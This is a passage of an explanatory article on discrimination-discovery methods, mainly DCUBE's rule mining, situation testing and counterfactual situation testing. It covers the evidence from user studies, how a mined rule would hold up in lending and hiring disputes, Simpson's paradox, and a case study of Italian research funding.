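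The same researchers then ran a larger experiment with 215 people in the United States, reported in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining* (Berendt and Preibusch, 2014). About half acted as bank clerks and decided whether to grant loans. The others acted as staff of an imaginary anti-discrimination agency and judged whether the bank was likely to grant the loans. Everyone saw a description of each applicant and four rules, some in favour of approval and some against, with a bar showing each rule's strength. Participants were instructed not to discriminate by sex, age, nationality or marital status.

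Berendt and Preibusch divided the participants in each role into three groups. One group saw only rules without these traits, another saw rules that included them with a warning in red, and the third saw the same rules without a warning. In both roles, participants who did not see the traits, or saw them with a warning, made significantly more correct decisions than those who saw them without one. For example, the agency group that did not see the traits was right in 184 of 240 decisions (76.7%).

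Hiding protected traits had an advantage partly because of how the task was designed. Participants who saw no protected traits only had to weigh all the rules they were shown, while the others had to notice and ignore some rules, and would get the wrong answer if they forgot. Comparing the red warning with no warning is fairer because both groups saw the same rules. This comparison supports the basic idea behind DCUBE-GUI that drawing attention to a protected trait helps people take account of it properly.

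Participants also marked which of 12 possible reasons had counted for or against the loan. Among the bank clerks, those who saw rules with the protected traits hidden gave the most accurate and least discriminatory reasons, followed by those who saw the red warning. In the agency role, participants who saw the red warning were best at identifying every factor in the rules, including the protected ones. The difference from hiding the traits had a p-value of 0.02, above the 0.01 level that Berendt and Preibusch used for their other results, but they counted it as support for their hypothesis. Depending on the task, between 3% and 14% of the bank clerks who saw no protected traits in the rules still gave one as a reason.

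This larger experiment used an imaginary tool with a deliberately simple display, not DCUBE-GUI. The features of the applicants and the rules were largely random. Nobody in either study wrote an SQL query or searched a database. The participants were members of the public, not lawyers or investigators, and the ban on using the four traits had none of the exceptions that real laws contain. The results are useful to someone designing a screen for loan officers or regulators, but they don't show whether a legal team could use DCUBE to investigate a real lender.

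### What became of DCUBE

In 2013 anyone could download DCUBE from the Pisa laboratory's website, along with documentation and a demonstration. Ruggieri has since discontinued it, and the site is available only as an archived copy. He now directs users to DD, a Python library that searches for discrimination against groups. DD also replaces LP2DD, the Prolog system that preceded DCUBE, and a later tool that compared individuals with similar applicants.

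DD contains algorithms from several papers, and Ruggieri cites the May 2010 article on rule mining as its main reference. The method of extracting and comparing rules has therefore outlasted the Oracle system, but an analyst would now use it in Python.

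## What a DCUBE result could prove to a regulator or a court

Suppose DCUBE's database contains the rule "sex = female, purpose = new car → credit refused", with an elift of 2. The bank's analyst could read the files covered by the rule and change a lending criterion before anyone complained. A government analyst could use the rule to decide which bank to inspect. In a lawsuit, a technical consultant for the complainant would look for rules that match her case, and a consultant for the bank would look for lawful reasons for them. A researcher could track the rule from year to year without accusing anyone. Most of these people need a rule only to find the right files, but the complainant needs one that a court will accept as evidence.

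### How a rule would enter a dispute

Prima facie evidence proves a point unless the other side rebuts it. In their chapter for Custers and colleagues, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini note that a complainant needs to show only that the decision-maker treated one person less favourably than another. That can be hard to prove, so she may rely instead on a pattern in the treatment of her group. To do this with a rule, she shows that she belongs to group A, that her application fits context B, and that the rule reaches the threshold α. A black applicant from New York City could use the example rule with an elift of 3, but one from Buffalo could not.

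The lender then has to justify the practice behind the refusals. Under the EU test that Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini quote, the practice must serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American law has a similar defence called business necessity.

In a real case, the complainant would still have to persuade the court that the gap is large enough, because no legislature has fixed α. She would also need the records, which the lender holds. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may take the employer's silence into account.

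A claimant may also have to identify the practice that caused the disparity. In a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the US Supreme Court said that a statistical disparity is not enough if the claimant cannot point to a policy that caused it. The rule "race = black, city = New York → refused" contains a group, a place and an outcome, but no policy. A rule about a postcode comes closer to identifying one, because a lender may use postcodes as a criterion.

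In the EU, the burden of proof still shifts as Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini describe. Under the directives on race, employment and sex equality, once a complainant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove there was none. The Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, also recognises pay discrimination based on sex combined with another protected trait, so it covers groups such as older women. In the United States, Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, the American law on indirect discrimination. But the order could not repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which lets workers and job applicants bring such claims themselves, so an American user of a tool like DCUBE is now more likely to be a private claimant's consultant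 than a federal investigator.

### The defence of a genuine job requirement

An employer might accept that it rejected many women but argue that they lacked a skill the job required. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini express this defence as a comparison of rules. MPI-SWS's slides give figures for their example, a company hiring in New York:

| Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Female, New York → not hired | 58% |
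| Cannot drive a truck, New York → not hired | 81% |
| Female, New York → cannot drive a truck | 91% |

The company argues that the rule about women merely reflects the rule about driving. To test this argument, call being unable to drive a truck D. The rule "A, B → C" is a *p-instance* of the neutral rule "D, B → C" if

confidence(A, B → D) ≥ p

and

confidence(D, B → C) ≥ p × confidence(A, B → C)

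where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the test is. The first condition requires that nearly everyone in the group lacks the skill. The second requires that the company rejects people without the skill about as often as it rejects the group, or more often. Here the first condition holds for any p up to 0.91. The second always holds, since 0.81 is already more than 0.58. The defence therefore passes for any p up to 0.91.

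A value of p close to 1 does not rule out discrimination, although the slides conclude that it does. In their figures, of every 100 women who applied, 91 could not drive a truck and nine could. The company hired 42 of the 100, so at least 33 of the women it hired could not drive one. Unless the file mixes driving jobs with other jobs, the company can hardly call the skill necessary. It could also have rejected all nine women who could drive a truck and still passed the test. A better check is to add the skill to the context and compare women with other applicants separately among those who can drive a truck and those who cannot.

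When Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini applied the p-instance test to the German credit data, they found that the vast majority of the discriminatory rules could be explained by neutral ones. They concluded that prima facie evidence of discrimination is extremely difficult to establish. But a program searching more than a million neutral rules will often find a match, and a match does not make the neutral ground lawful. For example, a rule about a postcode could appear to explain a lender's refusals of black applicants when it is actually evidence of redlining.

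Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini specify that D must be a legitimate requirement, and somebody with legal knowledge has to judge whether it is. With a short list of requirements that a court might accept, an analyst could use the test to remove the rules with an obvious defence and investigate the rest.

### Simpson's paradox and the question of cause

A rule that no job requirement explains still does not show that the decision-maker refused people because of their group. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini illustrate the problem with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed in 1975. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The relative chance was about 0.8, at the four-fifths line, although the elift for rejection was only about 1.1. When Bickel and his colleagues compared men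 and women within each department, they found no general bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

An invented university with two departments shows how this can happen:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department X | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Department Y | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Whole university | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

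The university rejects 72% of the women and 60% of all applicants, so the elift is 1.2. When the analyst adds the department to the context, the elift is exactly 1 in both departments. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a gap in the combined figures disappears or reverses within every subgroup.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini argue that if each department makes its own decisions, the rules to examine are those for single departments. That works for a claim that admissions committees favoured men. But if women applied to department Y because department X had discouraged them, comparing applicants within departments would hide part of the unfair treatment.

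*Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), a paper to which Turini contributed, explains the difference in causal terms. Group membership affects the decision through a *mediator*, as when unequal access to education leaves a group with fewer qualifications. A *confounder* is associated with both the group and the decision but does not result from belonging to the group. An analyst who wants the full effect of group membership should adjust for confounders but not for mediators. The paper acknowledges that the two can be difficult to tell apart, and a database of rules does not show which is which.

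The reverse of Simpson's paradox can also occur, when local gaps in opposite directions cancel out and the overall figures look fair. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues call this *Yule's effect* and warn that attempts to fix unfairness can cause it. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it for each racial group so that it would recognise high earners in every group about equally well nationwide. The average gap fell from 0.258 to 0.119, but some groups in some states ended up worse off. In Connecticut, for example, the original model was better than average at recognising high earners among Asian residents, but the adjusted model was worse than average. A bank that repairs its overall figures would therefore need to search for local disparities again.

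### Comparing similar people

The Berkeley case is one example of a broader objection. A rule compares a whole group with everyone in the context, even if the two differ in ways that may lawfully affect the decision. A bank could respond to a rule about women and new-car loans by showing that the women had more debt. The analyst could add debt to the context, then income, then employment, but each extra condition leaves fewer people to compare.

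Ruggieri and Turini came to accept this objection. In a 2013 case study with Andrea Romei, *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, they called it the main limitation of the rule-based approach, including the version built on Oracle. They used a method that Luong, Ruggieri and Turini had published in 2011, based on *situation testing*. In situation testing, investigators send out pairs of applicants who match in everything relevant except, for example, race, and see whether the employer or landlord treats them differently.

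Luong, Ruggieri and Turini searched past records for comparable applicants. For each woman whom a lender refused, their program finds the women and the men most similar to her, comparing only characteristics that may lawfully affect the decision. It then subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's. If the lender refused three of the four most similar women and one of the four most similar men, the difference is 50 percentage points. The program labels the woman a possible victim of discrimination if the difference reaches a chosen threshold. Another program then searches for traits that the labelled women share.

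### The research-funding study

Romei and colleagues applied this method to real decisions on 3,790 proposals that young scientists had submitted to the Italian research ministry in 2008. The ministry ran one programme for researchers without permanent posts and another for those with them. In the second, 100 of 1,194 proposals led by men passed peer review (8.4%), compared with 31 of 792 led by women (3.9%). The risk ratio was only 1.05 because reviewers rejected nearly everybody, but the relative chance was 0.46.

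The data came in an Oracle database, but the researchers did not mine it for rules in the way DCUBE does, because that would have produced a huge number of overlapping contexts. They compared each rejected proposal by a woman with the eight most similar proposals led by women and the eight led by men. They then selected four contexts in which women appeared to do especially badly:

| Proposals | Men's that passed | Women's that passed |
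|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, with two or more young researchers costing at least €244,000, and a leader with at most 12 publications, averaging at least 8.4 authors each | 2 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| Physical and analytical chemistry, with a leader aged 35 or under and a total cost of at least €1.358 million | 2 of 9 | 0 of 11 |
| At least €187,000 for young researchers and €70,000 for researchers with an established reputation | 4 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
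| Leader with a permanent post, aged 32 or under, asking for at least €310,000 | 16 of 131 | 1 of 70 |

The small numbers make the first three contexts weak evidence. If reviewers had picked two of the 33 life sciences proposals at random, both would have been men's about 5% of the time. In the chemistry context, the figure is 19%. The researchers then tested each context with logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. But they used the same proposals that had suggested the contexts, so the tests don't independently confirm the findings.

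The last context is stronger. After adjusting for other recorded factors, Romei and colleagues estimated that a woman's odds of passing there were 0.30 times a man's. But a lawyer could have found the main disparity without data mining, because an ordinary regression on the whole of that programme had already given 0.42. The estimates are too imprecise to show that women did relatively worse in the narrower context.

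Romei and colleagues found a possible lawful explanation in the context that included both young and established researchers. The women's proposals tended to allocate a larger share of the money to established researchers. The ministry wanted to support young ones, so reviewers may have marked these proposals down. The ministry had set no explicit limit on such spending, and Romei and colleagues left the question of whether the explanation was lawful to legal argument.

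Missing information limits the whole study. The researchers knew how many publications each applicant had but not how good they were. They excluded the later interview stage because the panel could judge qualities that the data did not record, such as how well an applicant answered questions. Courts face the same problem with any statistical comparison, since a respondent can always suggest another relevant difference. Comparing similar people at least accounts for the differences in the records.

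### Comparing people with who they might have been

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, argue that matching people on characteristics such as salary can itself be unfair. If employers have underpaid women, a woman who earns $35,000 might have earned more as a man. Their method uses a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects salary and savings, to estimate what her finances would have been as a man. In their example, the estimated salary is about $50,800. The method then compares women whose finances resemble hers with men whose finances resemble that estimate.

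The researchers tested the method on 5,000 artificial loan applicants, including 1,712 women whose salaries and account balances they had reduced. An imaginary bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000. With groups of 15, the new method flagged 288 women, while ordinary situation testing flagged 55.

The bank's formula did not include sex, so a man and a woman with the same finances would always get the same decision. The 55 cases arose because the people compared had similar but not identical finances. On average, the women in those comparisons had a salary of $94,372 and a balance of $26,093, for a score of about $224,800, just below the cutoff. The men averaged $96,182 and $26,347, for a score of about $227,900, just above it. A bank's expert could use this to challenge any finding from situation testing in which many of the people compared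 are close to a cutoff.

Most of the additional cases have a different cause. Where only the new method flagged a woman, the bank refused 92% of the women and 99% of the men with finances like hers, but only 5% of the men who resembled her imagined male counterpart. The method therefore measures how unequal pay affects loan decisions, which may matter in a claim of indirect discrimination. The bank would reply that income affects whether people can repay. It could also dispute the causal model, which Alvarez and Ruggieri describe as an agreed view of the problem and not necessarily the correct one. The two sides in a lawsuit have strong reasons to disagree about that model.

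### Whether officials have used these methods

There is no public record of a regulator or court using DCUBE. In 2016, six years after the DCUBE demonstration, Ruggieri and Turini wrote in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* that lawyers and practitioners, the tool's intended users, would accept such methods only if researchers tested them on real cases, refined them to comply with legal rules and ethical principles, and established a structured process for using them. ("KDD" stands for knowledge discovery in databases.) The process they proposed requires an expert to make several decisions, from choosing the relevant characteristics to judging whether a finding has a lawful explanation.

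The newer causal methods are also unproven as legal evidence. Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote in 2025 that nobody had used existing causal fairness methods outside academia, so it was still unclear whether these methods could provide the kind of evidence that courts expect.
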